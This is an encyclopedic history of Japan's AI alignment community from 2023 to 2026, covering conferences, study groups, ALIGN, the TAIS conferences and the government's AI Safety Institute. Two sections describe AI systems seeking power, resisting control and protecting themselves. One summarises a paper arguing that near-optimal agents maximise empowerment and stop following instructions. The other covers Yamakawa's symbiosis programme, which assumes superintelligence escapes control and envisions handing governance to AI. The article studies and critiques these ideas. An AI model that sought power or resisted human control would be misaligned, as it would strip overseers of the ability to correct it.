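# Japan's AI alignment and safety community, 2023 to 2026

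## Background and the first year: a conference and a study group, 2023

Japan's AI alignment and safety community is a small network of researchers, engineers and volunteers, most of them in Tokyo. It formed in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend. AI safety is the wider effort to prevent harm from AI, from faulty products to loss of human control, though Japanese organizations use the term in both narrow and wide senses. Many people in the community worry most about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. In 2023 the community mostly worked on field-building, which means recruiting, training, connecting and funding people so that a research field can grow.

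In January 2023 Blaine William Rogers, a machine-learning engineer living in Tokyo, started a weekly study group, AI Safety Tokyo. The London alignment company Conjecture and Araya, a Tokyo company working on AI and neuroscience, held the Japan AI Alignment Conference (JAC2023) in March. Nearly all the figures for both come from their organizers, who had a stake in the result.

### Before ChatGPT

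Japanese academics and officials had been discussing AI governance since the mid-2010s. *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024) traces the discussion from academic meetings on AI and society, which began in 2015, through the communications ministry's 2017 draft guidelines for AI research and development, to the 2019 Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) released its own ethical guidelines in February 2017. Under the ninth, future AI systems should follow the same ethical principles as the researchers who build them.

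Little of this concerned existential risk. Takahashi wrote that the main focus was on immediate problems such as bias, privacy and copyright, and that few Japanese researchers worked on alignment. He chaired a new alignment non-profit at the time, so he had a reason to stress the gap, but Krakovna, a visitor with no such reason, had formed a similar impression seven years earlier. In *Tokyo AI & Society Symposium*, Krakovna (2017) found Japanese researchers more willing than Western ones to talk about human-level AI and machine consciousness, but still mostly interested in near-term ethics.

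One group, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, did focus entirely on long-term AI. This non-profit promotes open development of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do the range of cognitive tasks that people do) modelled on the human brain. Its aim of building such a system makes it an unusual forerunner of a safety community. But its chairman, Hiroshi Yamakawa, argued in the Future of Life Institute's 2017 interview *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* that an AI designed after the brain would be easier to give human values. He also said that it was not at all too early for safety work, and that he wanted several methods for calculating the existential risk.

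Araya had been in the field since at least 2017. On 12 October that year, it held a one-day meeting with the University of Tokyo and two Cambridge research centres on how to make AI beneficial. The University of Tokyo's *Beneficial AI Tokyo* lists technical AI safety among the thirteen topics, and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who funds work on existential risk, among the speakers. Kanai's report to the communications ministry, *AI and SocietyとBeneficial AI Tokyoのご報告*, puts attendance at 90, while CSER's *AI & Society Symposium* (2017) puts it at around 100, with more than half from Japan and nearby countries. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership write that their company, GoodAI, and its AI Roadmap Institute ran a workshop in Araya's office the next day on avoiding a race to build advanced AI.

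These meetings show that serious discussion of AI safety in Tokyo began at least a year before 2018, the starting date the community uses. Koskinen, AI Safety Tokyo's volunteer director, wrote in a 2026 post, *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, that AI safety gatherings in Japan started in 2018 and became regular only after January 2023. The 2018 date probably refers to informal meetings of enthusiasts.

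In *AIスタートアップと社会* ("AI start-ups and society"), Ryota Kanai, Araya's founder and chief executive, gave the communications ministry two reasons for his company's interest in AI ethics. He said Araya was trying to build conscious, general AI, and so had to think about how such systems might arise and what people might owe them. Araya also sold help with adopting AI, and ill-founded alarm about the technology could put customers off. Kanai asked the ministry to consider training people in the technical side of AI ethics, which comes close to asking for alignment researchers. His example was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people value from what they do.

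### The Japan AI Alignment Conference

Conjecture's staff had visited Japan before and found researchers there willing to listen. The company's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* explains that it planned the event because AI safety was already being discussed in Japan but alignment had received very little attention. It planned for 30 to 40 people. In the best case, it hoped to start a conversation about alignment in Japan that would continue on its own, and in a middling case, to meet two or three sharp researchers eager to work on the problem. The public announcement by Conjecture and Araya added the aim of showing Western researchers how people in Japan thought about safety.

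The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on existential risk, funded the conference. *April 2023*, the fund's report on its grants, lists the sum as $72,827 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Caleb Parikh, who assessed the application, knew of very little safety outreach to strong academic communities in Asia and liked the plan to bring senior Japanese researchers together with alignment researchers from Britain and the United States. Parikh, who did not know Japan's AI scene, could vouch for the Western researchers on the guest list but found the Japanese ones hard to judge.

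Parikh also had two doubts about the applicant. The first was that the conference might give Conjecture too much influence, given concerns about the integrity and judgement of its chief executive, Connor Leahy. The second was that any organisation with flexible funds can show a funder its most attractive project, then spend the money it would have put into that project on something the funder likes less. To account for both doubts, Parikh treated the grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been. Parikh called this discount unreliable, but still judged the case for the grant "pretty solid".

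The conference took place on 11 and 12 March 2023 at a conference centre in Kudanshita, in central Tokyo. In the *JAC2023 Agenda* (2023) the organisers gave Saturday morning to common ground. Tallinn and Kanai compared AI safety in Japan and the West, Beren Millidge introduced alignment and its main research directions, Japanese participants presented their own safety research, and everyone then broke into groups of five to clear up questions. In the afternoon Leahy and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, took questions about risk. Participants then chose among four themes:

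- interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model;
- the theory of alignment, and how much of it anyone can work out without experiments;
- whether existing alignment techniques were sufficient for the capabilities of existing models;
- policy, governance and field-building, including how to strengthen the Japanese safety scene.

Sunday was set aside for the participants. In the programme that Conjecture and Araya (2023) published beforehand, the two sides approached the subject differently. Yamakawa was to speak on "digital sapience" and Kanai on consciousness and intelligence, while Richard Ngo would present the arguments for expecting misaligned AI and Siméon Campos would introduce governance. The afternoon was for concrete plans: research proposals, careers, funding, and ways to stay in touch.

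Sixty-five people took part, 21 from the West and 27 from Japan in person and 17 online, and the organisers turned others away. The grant comes to roughly $1,500 for each of the 48 people who attended in person. That figure excludes the time of two Conjecture operations employees, one working half-time on the event for three months and the other a tenth of their time. It also excludes the weekend participants gave up, and the travel and any days off work for visitors from abroad.

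In the survey afterwards, 91% of respondents said they would recommend the conference to a friend. They rated networking the most valuable part, and most gave every other section four out of five. Nearly all the Japanese respondents said they now knew more about alignment, and a majority of respondents reported feeling urgency and wanting to direct their research towards the problem. Western participants rated the event lower, and one called it no help at all. Conjecture does not report how many people answered, and invited guests surveyed soon after a free and sociable weekend were always likely to respond favourably. The difference between the Japanese and Western responses is more informative than the 91%. The conference worked as an introduction for newcomers, but Conjecture judged that it probably did nothing for the research ideas of people who already knew the field.

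Conjecture acknowledged several mistakes. It had not assessed participants' ability beforehand, and some "didn't appear very skilled". It sent invitations late, and RIKEN, one of Japan's leading research institutes, had an internal event the same weekend. The introductory talk was too fast and too technical for people working in a second language, and the word "alignment" translated poorly into Japanese, which made the idea of a misaligned system harder to grasp. Differing assumptions about whether advanced AI would be friendly were another obstacle. The closing sessions were meant to produce plans, but some participants left with no research agenda and no idea where to look for funding.

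A participant in the weekend's discussions raised a different complaint on the forum LessWrong, in a reply to *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan* (Kadoi, 2023). They had met nobody there with experience of running systems that lives depend on, such as aircraft or nuclear plants, and thought many conversations felt like a game as a result. Another commenter asked why Japan deserved a special effort when progress towards powerful AI seemed to be coming from the United States. One reply was that Japanese academics might be less hostile to alignment than Western ones, and that the ideas could then return to America with a better reputation. This was a guess, and nothing at the conference tested it.

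### World A and World B

Conjecture had seen several early results by the time it wrote its postmortem. Participants, including the effective altruism organisers Anneke Pogarell and Moon Nagai, had set up a Slack channel called AI Alignment Japan, which had nearly 150 members. Some people had begun translating alignment texts into Japanese. Conjecture was talking to two researchers about projects, and Araya had hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full-time.

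Conjecture said its evidence fitted two possible futures, so it did not treat these results as proof that the event had been worth its cost. In "World A", a few bright students and companies are now chatting about alignment, but the conversation may not grow and may never contribute ideas to the field. In "World B", the conversation grows, and valuable research or argument can be expected to follow. The cost was already spent, and the benefit had yet to appear. In World A, Conjecture thought it should probably not run more events of this kind, though another host might do better. In World B, more such events seemed useful, though perhaps with someone else in charge.

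The test is a good one because it sets aside the numbers organisers most like to quote. A Slack channel with 150 members, a full room and a high satisfaction score are consistent with both worlds. Araya's hire is stronger evidence because a company was paying a salary for the work, though Araya was also the co-host and had wanted such people for years. However, Conjecture did not say when to apply the test or how much research would count as World B, so an optimist could postpone the verdict indefinitely. Some of the Japanese participants were thinking of founding an alignment organisation, which the fund's report mentions and which is an early sign in the optimist's favour. They went on to found what became the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN).

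### AI Safety Tokyo

Rogers had started his group, AI Safety Tokyo, before any of this. The group gives January 2023 as its founding date, although its entry on the Effective Altruism Forum lists it as active since 2022. He had a master's degree in computer science and mathematics, four years' experience as a machine-learning engineer, and good enough Japanese to approach people and invite them to lunch. A visa problem kept him from seeking grants, so he paid for everything himself. In his account of the first year, which the group posted on the funding site Manifund in early 2024, he wrote that to his knowledge, "after some light research", he had been the only person in Japan inclined to work on AI safety. Kanai and Yamakawa were in fact already interested in it. The remark suggests that English-speaking engineers in Tokyo at first had little contact with the Japanese researchers who had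 been meeting since 2017.

The core of the group was a weekly benkyōkai, or study group, where members discussed a new paper or policy change in English, at a level that an interested technical layperson could follow. Most were mid-career professionals and academics from employers such as Google, Amazon, Rakuten and the University of Tokyo. Yudkowsky came as a guest lecturer. Rogers also spoke to a general audience at TEDxOtemachi, to undergraduates at the Shibaura Institute of Technology and to a meeting of lawyers. The group held informal afternoon coffees to talk about GPT-4 and the risks of AI.

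In its first year, AI Safety Tokyo held 47 weekly sessions, with between 4 and 13 people at each and 7 on average. Fifty-two different people came, 31 of them more than once. Those figures imply about 330 attendances in total, so the 31 who returned must have come about ten times each on average. The group was a small circle of regulars with occasional visitors, which is an achievement for an unpaid organiser and harder to bring about than filling a room once. It also overlapped with the conference crowd. Nagai, for example, helped set up the Slack channel and belonged to the study group, so adding the 52 to the 150 would not give the size of the community.

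Rogers also claimed that the group had turned at least four mid-career people towards safety work. He said one was working closely with ALIGN. Another had taught on an AI governance course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact and was starting an organisation to share good safety practice among AI companies. A third was looking into a move to safety research, and a fourth was looking for engineering jobs on the safety teams of large AI companies.

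Even for the first two, it is uncertain how much the group contributed to the change. People who give up an evening a week to read safety papers are already leaning that way, and in 2023 the subject became front-page news worldwide. Rogers himself wrote that his group could not take full credit for the Japanese scene. One member said in a testimonial that without Rogers they would have been far less interested in changing career, but Rogers chose the testimonials and was using them to sell something.

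### Selling the first year

Rogers was selling an impact certificate, a tradable share in the credit for a piece of charitable work. Usually, investors pay for a project at the start and receive certificates. If the project succeeds, a large funder later buys the certificates at a price that reflects the good done, and the investors keep the profit. Rogers instead offered a certificate for his first year of work after the year had ended, at a minimum valuation of $60,000. Manifund let him keep 99% of the certificate, which left 1%, or $600 at that valuation, for investors.

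He based the $60,000 price on the pay of university effective altruism group organisers, who received between $60,000 and $95,000 a year from two large funders. The price therefore reflected what an organiser's time would have cost rather than the effect of the seminars, which was what was being sold.

Commenters on Manifund saw several problems. A user named Jason asked how much of the year's value Rogers himself had created, since everyone who had helped could in theory sell a certificate too, and buyers would then pay for the same impact several times. Rogers first answered that the final funder should work this out and that every impact market had this problem. He then claimed credit for all the listed successes except those he had explicitly credited to others. Luis Costigan, a member of the group, supported him and disclosed that they were friends.

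Saul Munn objected that the work would be paid for in arrears twice, first by investors and then by a bigger funder. Investors in these markets earn their return by backing a project before anyone knows how it will turn out, but this work was finished, so they could bet only on whether the bigger funder would buy. Munn put in $50 to encourage others and would have paid more at a valuation of $20,000 or $5,000. Alyssa Riceman thought the work valuable but stayed out because of the price. Austin Chen, who had visited Tokyo that January, promised to bring the offer up to its minimum funding level. He cited the dedication that weekly sessions require and the coming Technical AI Safety conference (TAIS), which Rogers was helping to organise. Rogers conceded that his certificate was "not a great fit" for the site. He had been applying for a grant and had selected the certificate option because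 it was available.

### The second year

In 2025, Rogers posted an update covering the second year and the start of the third. Another 54 people had come to the seminars, taking the total past 100. Only 16 of the 54 (30%) had returned, compared with 60% of the first year's newcomers. Some of that drop was because the seminar had gone from weekly to monthly and recent arrivals had had few chances to come back. Average attendance was still 7, and 13 people had been to two of the last three sessions. The group had also run 14 less technical seminars for business people with the short-lived AI Industry Foundation, reaching 31 more people.

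Rogers moved back to the United Kingdom in late 2024. The group continued without him, which is better evidence of its health than the attendance figures, since many volunteer groups stop when the founder leaves. Rogers wrote that several regular members wanted careers in safety and lacked only good openings in Japan, so he appealed to universities willing to supervise doctoral students and to companies that might hire. He added that the group was shorter of people with time than of money, although with money it could have paid someone to run it full-time. AI Safety Tokyo still holds its seminars in English and refers people who prefer to study in Japanese to ALIGN.

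## A Japanese network and an annual conference, 2023 to 2026

ALIGN is a non-profit that grew out of JAC2023. Its members talk mainly in Japanese, and it serves people whom an English-language study group could not easily reach.

ALIGN started in 2023 and probably held its public launch about a year later, though sources disagree on when it began. OIST's *WCCI 2024 AIガバナンス公開フォーラム* (2024), the programme of a public forum on AI governance in Yokohama, includes an abstract in which Takahashi dates ALIGN to 2023. The slides that Takahashi showed there on 30 June 2024 give "Sep. 2024", which was still two months away. The earlier date is right, because AI Safety Tokyo had already described ALIGN in early 2024 as a new organisation founded in the wake of JAC2023. The date on the slide may be a misprint, since the same deck dates the Future of Life Institute to 2024, although that institute had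 interviewed Yamakawa in 2017. Or it may refer to a planned launch. Takahashi announced a flagship event for 9 September 2024, and Kadoi, writing nearly a year and a half after his forum question of 2023, described a symposium held the day before to celebrate ALIGN's establishment.

### People and activities

Takahashi, the chair, is a project professor at Keio University and leads a laboratory at RIKEN, where he works on AI for science. Kanai is the co-founder. The other directors are Yamakawa, Ippei Fujisawa and Yusuke Hayashi. Fujisawa is a researcher at Araya with a background in physics, and Hayashi, who previously worked at the Bank of Japan, specialises in physics and machine learning. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, is an outside adviser. Kanai and Yamakawa had been speaking about AI safety since 2017, so ALIGN mostly organised people who were already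 interested.

In its first year or so, ALIGN ran webinars with foreign researchers and study groups on interpretability, governance and "guaranteed safe AI", the attempt to prove mathematically that a system will stay within set limits. With JSAI, it held a contest for scenarios of a future with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Takahashi also announced an introductory alignment course for 10 July 2024, calling it the first in Japanese. It may have been the first formal course, but according to AI Safety Tokyo's account of 2023, Nagai was already hosting an online study group in Japanese at introductory and intermediate levels.

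Takahashi counted about 100 active members on ALIGN's Slack workspace in June 2024. A year later, Hayashi (2025) reported more than 290 community members in *AIアライメントの新たな地平* ("New horizons in AI alignment"). The network grew, but it may not have tripled, because the first figure covers only active members and the second may include inactive ones.

Webinar audiences were much smaller. The AI Alignment Network's event page for *#2 Tan Zhi Xuan on the pluralism in AI Alignment* records 22 people. *ALIGN Webinar #13 with Allison Duettmann* (2025) drew 35, and *ALIGN Webinar #14 with Vanessa Kosoy*, on a difficult mathematical theory of agents, drew 61. These counts probably include people who registered but did not attend. According to Koskinen, ALIGN had six board members, monthly panel talks and almost no budget by August 2026.

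### A map of the research

Hayashi began his case for doing alignment research in Japan by conceding that the country is not even in the race to build artificial general intelligence. He argued that researchers who cannot join the race will move into newer fields such as safety, where they can contribute without seeing inside the leading companies' models. As an example, he cited OpenAI's o3, which outside bodies helped test for safety before its release. He also worried that the United States and China would each prioritize aligning AI with their own interests.

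Takahashi's scheme for the field crosses current and future AI with the single model and the whole society:

| | Current AI | Future AI |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Make systems follow the intentions of developers and users, and prevent misuse | Control more capable and autonomous systems, and align them with human values |
| Whole society | Build a harmonious society of people and AI | Build a harmonious society of people, AI and artificial general intelligence |

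Takahashi describes the top left corner as alignment or safety in the narrow sense, and ALIGN works mostly outside it. One project does deal with present-day models. It looks for the moment in training when a model learns a structure in its data by tracking the learning coefficient, which describes how fast the set of nearly optimal parameter settings grows as slightly more error is allowed. A change in the coefficient can indicate that the model has learned something new. Hayashi acknowledged that calculating it exactly is very hard even for toy models.

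### Why a better agent might seek power

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) examines what an ideally intelligent agent would do, starting from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of such an agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, weights each one by the evidence so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. No real computer can run it. A later version, Self-AIXI, learns instead of searching exhaustively. It predicts its own behaviour from a weighted mixture of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Under suitable assumptions, its performance approaches AIXI's as its experience grows without limit.

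Empowerment is an agent's influence over its future states. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's next *k* actions and the states that follow, or how much one could learn about the actions by seeing the results:

$$\mathcal{I}(z_k; h_{<t+k}) = \max_{p}\, I(z_k; h_{t<t+k} \mid h_{<t})$$

Here *z* is the sequence of actions, *h* is the history of what the agent has done and observed, and *p* is the distribution from which it draws its actions. An agent has zero empowerment if nothing it does changes what happens next, and two bits if it can reliably choose among four rooms.

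Empowerment is hard to calculate, so researchers use an estimate called variational empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi's core result splits this estimate into two parts:

$$\mathcal{E} = -\min_{\zeta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi^*_0 \,\|\, \zeta_0) + \dots + D(\pi^*_{k-1} \,\|\, \zeta_{k-1})\big] + \mathcal{I}$$

The first part is a penalty, averaged over possible histories. Here, π* is the optimal policy, ζ is the agent's current mixture, and the divergence *D* measures how far apart they are at each of the *k* steps. *D* is zero only when the two match. As the agent learns, ζ approaches π*, the penalty falls to zero, and the estimate rises to the true empowerment.

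Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an agent approaching the theoretical optimum also maximises its empowerment. Earlier work had explained power-seeking as a means of securing reward, but they argue that it can also come from a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open. If two regions offered the same short-term reward, such an agent would prefer the one where it had more control. On this view, even an AI with a harmless goal could seek power, including an AI scientist motivated purely by curiosity. Hayashi's slides present this as a dilemma for developers, in which general intelligence requires more autonomy but more autonomous agents tend to stop following instructions.

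The formula supports a weaker conclusion, because its second part, true empowerment, does not depend on how well the agent has learned. Learning makes the estimate more accurate but gives the agent no more influence. The prisoner in the locked cell could learn the optimal policy and still have zero empowerment. To show that the agent would seek states with more options, Hayashi and Takahashi add that maximising reward often requires control. That is plausible, but it is close to the older explanation they set out to extend. They ran no experiments, and they assume unlimited computing power and an environment that the agent already counts among its hypotheses. The paper gives a reason to study power-seeking in curious agents but does not prove that capable AI must become uncontrollable.

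### From control to coexistence

Yamakawa has built a research programme on the possibility that humanity cannot control superintelligence as it wishes. In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (2024), he assumed that it cannot, and asked what could still improve people's chances of survival and welfare. He wrote that the results might never be used if superintelligence is more than a century away, if humanity halts its development, or if someone finds a way to control it.

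He went further a year later with *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), which he launched under his own name on 13 June at a technology fair near Tokyo. It calls symbiosis humanity's "most promising route to a sustainable future". Signatories affirm that people and AIs should flourish together, protect each other's well-being and avert catastrophe. The first to sign included the mathematician Shunichi Amari, the American safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and the science-fiction writer Satoshi Hase. In *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*, Yamakawa reported that more than 170 people had signed by mid-July, though he also reported hesitation.

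He explained the plan to the hesitant at a meeting in Tokyo on 15 July. AI Alignment Network's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* summarises his argument. AI that improves itself will become too capable for people to control fully, and might push humanity aside to protect itself. But people already have nuclear weapons and other means of destroying themselves, and friendly AIs could help manage those. Yamakawa therefore thought humanity's chances were better with such partners than alone. He proposed four measures:

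- "emergent machine ethics", or guiding AIs to form ethical rules of their own that favour humanity;
- an "AI immune system", in which AIs watch for and restrain rogue ones;
- an international treaty for joint defence by humans and AIs;
- decentralised human organisations that AIs trust, to manage a gradual handover from human-led to AI-led governance.

A reader on LessWrong objected that equal coexistence with superintelligence would require solving the alignment or control problem, because without a solution the system could, and eventually would, do something people considered catastrophic. Another reader replied that the manifesto implied more spending on alignment and control, and did not require the relationship to be equal. They also saw it as a plan for cases where control fails and the resulting AI is neither fully aligned nor fully hostile.

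The reply makes a good case for some research of this kind, but it defends a more modest position than the manifesto's. The launch announcement advocated "equal coexistence with AI", and the manifesto presents symbiosis as the best route, not a fallback. *Emergent Machine Ethics* (Yamakawa and Endo, 2025) also describes a choice between a "Control Paradigm" and an egalitarian "Symbiosis Paradigm". Two of the four measures are also open to the original objection, since the AIs in the immune system would already have to be trustworthy, and guiding an AI towards ethics that favour humanity is very close to aligning it.

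The AI also has to benefit from symbiosis. Asked how it might, Yamakawa suggested that AIs could learn from the robustness and redundancy that biological societies have developed over long periods. That would give an AI a reason to study people, but not necessarily a reason to keep them flourishing.

Yamakawa held three more dialogues in 2025, and on 1 January 2026 the programme became a chapter of ALIGN. Its council includes philosophers, neuroscientists and entrepreneurs as well as AI researchers. In his founding statement, *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"* (2026), Yamakawa invited researchers, volunteers and donors to get in touch and said the chapter would work out its mission later.

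### Why existential risk gets little attention

Yamakawa's supporters see Japanese culture as an advantage. At the July meeting, Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher who had signed early, said he had agreed almost by reflex because he grew up with Astro Boy, the robot hero of Osamu Tezuka's comics. Others in the community have used the same culture to explain why people in Japan worry so little about existential risk.

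The organisers of JAC2023 offered two versions of this explanation. In the simpler one, Japan is more optimistic about technology than the West and expects AI to live in harmony with people. In the subtler one, ideas with Buddhist and Shinto roots lead people to expect a superintelligence to be conscious and aligned by default. The evidence for both came mostly from conversations at one weekend event, where language was already a problem.

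Yamakawa has given a longer list of causes. It includes polytheism, friendly robots in anime, and *sontaku*, the habit of guessing what superiors want and holding back dissent. He adds a preference for concrete cases over abstract argument, and flexible regulation that can put off long-term problems. Other causes on his list have little to do with culture. He says people underestimate how soon general AI could arrive, find extinction too large to take seriously, and have trouble following a debate held mostly in English. Yamakawa knows the setting well, but his list is an insider's judgement, and he does not rank the causes.

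NDTV's *Make the Robot Your Colleague, Not Overlord*, an opinion column about the manifesto, cites an Ipsos poll in which 25% of Japanese respondents said products using AI made them nervous, the lowest share of any country, compared with 64% of Americans. This fits the cultural explanation but does not establish it, because the question was about products and Japan also has economic reasons to welcome AI. In *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka*, an interview by the American think tank CSIS, Habuka mentions Japan's robot-friendly culture but also its ageing population and shortage of workers.

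Koskinen is more hopeful. He argues that Japanese culture values safety and caution as well as technology, and that relatively little effort could resolve this tension in favour of AI safety. *Reconciling tradition and innovation* (Nakayama, 2024) also describes an ingrained aversion to risk, but presents it as a threat to Japan's progress in AI. Neither Koskinen nor Nakayama measures this caution, and a company may be slow to adopt a chatbot for reasons other than fear of extinction. Koskinen was also appealing for donations, which gave him a reason to think that a small amount of money would achieve a lot.

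Language has the most direct evidence, which comes from the community's own conference.

### TAIS in Tokyo and Oxford

AI Safety Tokyo and the AI company Noeon Research held the first Technical AI Safety conference (TAIS) on 5 and 6 April 2024 in Odaiba, on Tokyo Bay, with help from ALIGN and others. The two hosts had overlapping staff, since AI Safety Tokyo lists Rogers as a Noeon employee. Unlike JAC2023, a workshop for invited participants that did little for experts, TAIS was an open lecture series. Its organisers wanted to show newcomers how safety research works and also be useful to experienced researchers.

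Their account, *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well* (2024), reports 18 talks and 105 people attending in person, including the speakers. About 400 people watched some of the live stream, but never more than 18 at once. Speakers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Araya and several research non-profits, and included Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS and Hendrycks. Kidd met ALIGN's representatives there and later gave the network a talk on building the field, published as *Ryan Kidd on AI safety fieldbuilding*.

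The organisers had learned from JAC2023 and checked whether experts had benefited. Of the 19 speakers, 15 answered the survey, and 13 said the conference had justified their time. That is 68% of all speakers, counting the four who did not answer as dissatisfied. About 45% of in-person attendees reported meeting a new research collaborator, though the organisers cautioned that it was too early to know whether any useful research would follow.

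The conference was less successful at reaching Japanese people. Only about 21 attendees (20%) were native Japanese speakers, although the organisers had translated the website and press releases and written to many Japanese universities. Simultaneous translation of the talks had been too expensive. The organisers suggested that people who would not enjoy an event in English had stayed away, or that AI safety interested foreign residents more than Japanese nationals. Their survey could not distinguish between these explanations because it reached only attendees.

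TAIS 2025 was smaller than the previous year's conference. Technical AI Safety Conference's *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025* (2025) advertised a free afternoon at Tokyo Midtown on 12 April, with one workshop by Kanai on AI consciousness and another by Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI on securing advanced AI. The format suited the previous year's feedback, in which 60% of respondents asked for more structured networking and only 30% for more lectures. The event page lists 169 people who "went", but the room had 120 seats, so this is probably the number who registered.

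In 2026 the conference moved from Japan to Oxford. *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* (2026) lists the venue as the Examination Schools, with room for 300 people, and the date as 14 May. Noeon remained a partner, joined by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Rogers moderated a panel. None of the eight confirmed speakers came from a Japanese institution, and the governance panel covered the United States, China and the European Union.

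Koskinen blames the conference's move on money. He thinks it was good enough for Noeon to pitch in Oxford, but Tokyo lacked the funded organisations to keep it. He may be right, but Rogers had already moved back to Britain in late 2024, and a volunteer conference tends to follow its organiser. Oxford was also easier for Western speakers to reach, and one attendee in 2024 had named jet lag as the main obstacle to coming back.

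### The eighteen-month aim

In June 2024, Takahashi set ALIGN the goal of making alignment and safety a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan by December 2025.

ALIGN appears to have missed its target for public discussion. Eight months after the deadline, Koskinen wrote that AI risks, especially existential risks, were still "almost unheard of" among politicians and the general public. Policy is harder to judge. The government already had an AI Safety Institute when Takahashi set the objective, so ALIGN cannot take credit for officials discussing safety, at least in the narrow sense. ALIGN produced its own research papers and study groups, but these do not show that alignment had become ordinary work in Japanese laboratories.

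*AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, by a Tokyo research engineer, describes a different public mood in 2026. It reports that a major newspaper put an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face on its front page the day after it happened, and that Japanese society showed both interest and concern. This suggests that a concrete incident can attract attention that years of webinars did not, which fits Yamakawa's point about concrete cases. However, one front page about news from abroad does not establish a trend.

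## The government's AI Safety Institute, 2024 to 2026

The government opened the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) on 14 February 2024, months before ALIGN's public launch. It is Japan's only AI safety body with a large budget. It came out of talks between governments, and most of its work so far concerns the reliability and security of AI products, not existential risk.

### Origins and structure

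In May 2023 Japan, as chair of the G7, proposed the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 countries agreed that December on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Britain had held the first AI Safety Summit in November, and Britain and the United States had begun setting up institutes to test AI models. In December Prime Minister Fumio Kishida gave the instruction that led to a similar institute in Japan.

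Official accounts differ on which of these events led to the institute. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) ("Directions for strengthening AISI"), a set of slides for a government committee, starts with the British summit and Kishida's instruction. AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2025) ("About AISI") credits both the Hiroshima process and the summit, but its July 2026 edition credits only the Hiroshima process. The Cabinet Office's account explains the timing better, because Kishida acted a month after the summit. It also fits the new body's resemblance to the British and American institutes.

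J-AISI has a secretariat inside IPA, the information technology agency under the economy ministry (METI) and the Digital Agency. In its July overview, J-AISI (2026) describes two committees above the secretariat. A council of 12 ministries and agencies, led by the Cabinet Office, considers government policy on AI safety. Its members include the health ministry, the police and the Ministry of Defence. A steering committee, chaired by J-AISI's director, considers the institute's plans. IPA shares the work with four other public bodies: RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics (NII), and the national institutes for industrial technology (AIST) and communications technology (NICT).

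Akiko Murakami has been the director of J-AISI since 2024. She joined IBM Japan's research laboratory in 1999 and moved in 2021 to the insurer Sompo Japan, where she is still chief data officer. In 2025 she also became group chief data officer at its parent company, Sompo Holdings.

The arrangement gives J-AISI contacts across the government but makes it slow. J-AISI's annual report, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), calls it a "virtual organization" whose parts follow different rules for handling information, and says its many layers of governance make it "difficult to respond flexibly and promptly". J-AISI has since simplified its secretariat, going from six teams in March 2026 to three in July.

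### What "safety" means, and what the law requires

J-AISI defines AI safety as a state in which people keep AI safe and fair enough to reduce its risks to society, including physical, psychological and economic harm. The definition also covers privacy, security against attack, and enough transparency for others to check a system. It does not mention alignment or loss of human control. Checking a hospital chatbot for biased answers counts as AI safety under this definition, but much of ALIGN's research would fit only loosely.

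J-AISI gives itself three roles. It supports the government with research and standards, acts as a hub for Japanese companies and researchers, and works towards international agreement. Its mandate also includes promoting innovation. In a draft of April 2026, the Cabinet Office describes J-AISI's purpose as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

The same draft would take J-AISI closer to the dangers that worry the volunteers. It proposes testing whether advanced models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and its roadmap to fiscal 2028, which starts in April 2028, includes the deployment of artificial general intelligence. The plans still concentrate on misuse and accidents, and include no research programme on giving AI systems the right goals.

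Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. Most of its duties fall on the government, which must adopt a basic plan for AI, issue guidelines in line with international norms, investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights or interests, and advise businesses. Businesses must cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no penalties. It does not require developers to submit models for testing before release or give J-AISI the power to block a model.

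J-AISI's role under the Act is mostly technical support. It plans to help the government with investigations under Article 16, for example into deepfakes and copyright infringement. It needs the developer's consent to examine an unreleased model.

The first basic plan, which the Cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025, called for J-AISI to double its staff immediately and evaluate AI models. The government drafted a revision in June 2026. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the draft proposed working more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers against misuse. The government had in mind Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model whose abilities had increased concern about cyberattacks.

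### Guides, tools and joint tests

J-AISI's main products are guides for companies. The *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* sets out what developers and providers should check. In March 2025, J-AISI extended it to systems that handle images and other media. A companion guide covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. After trying the method on a prototype, J-AISI added detailed procedures and a sample report to the guide. J-AISI also publishes a data-quality guidebook, which it updated in December 2025. Other guides cover responding to AI incidents and appointing a chief AI officer.

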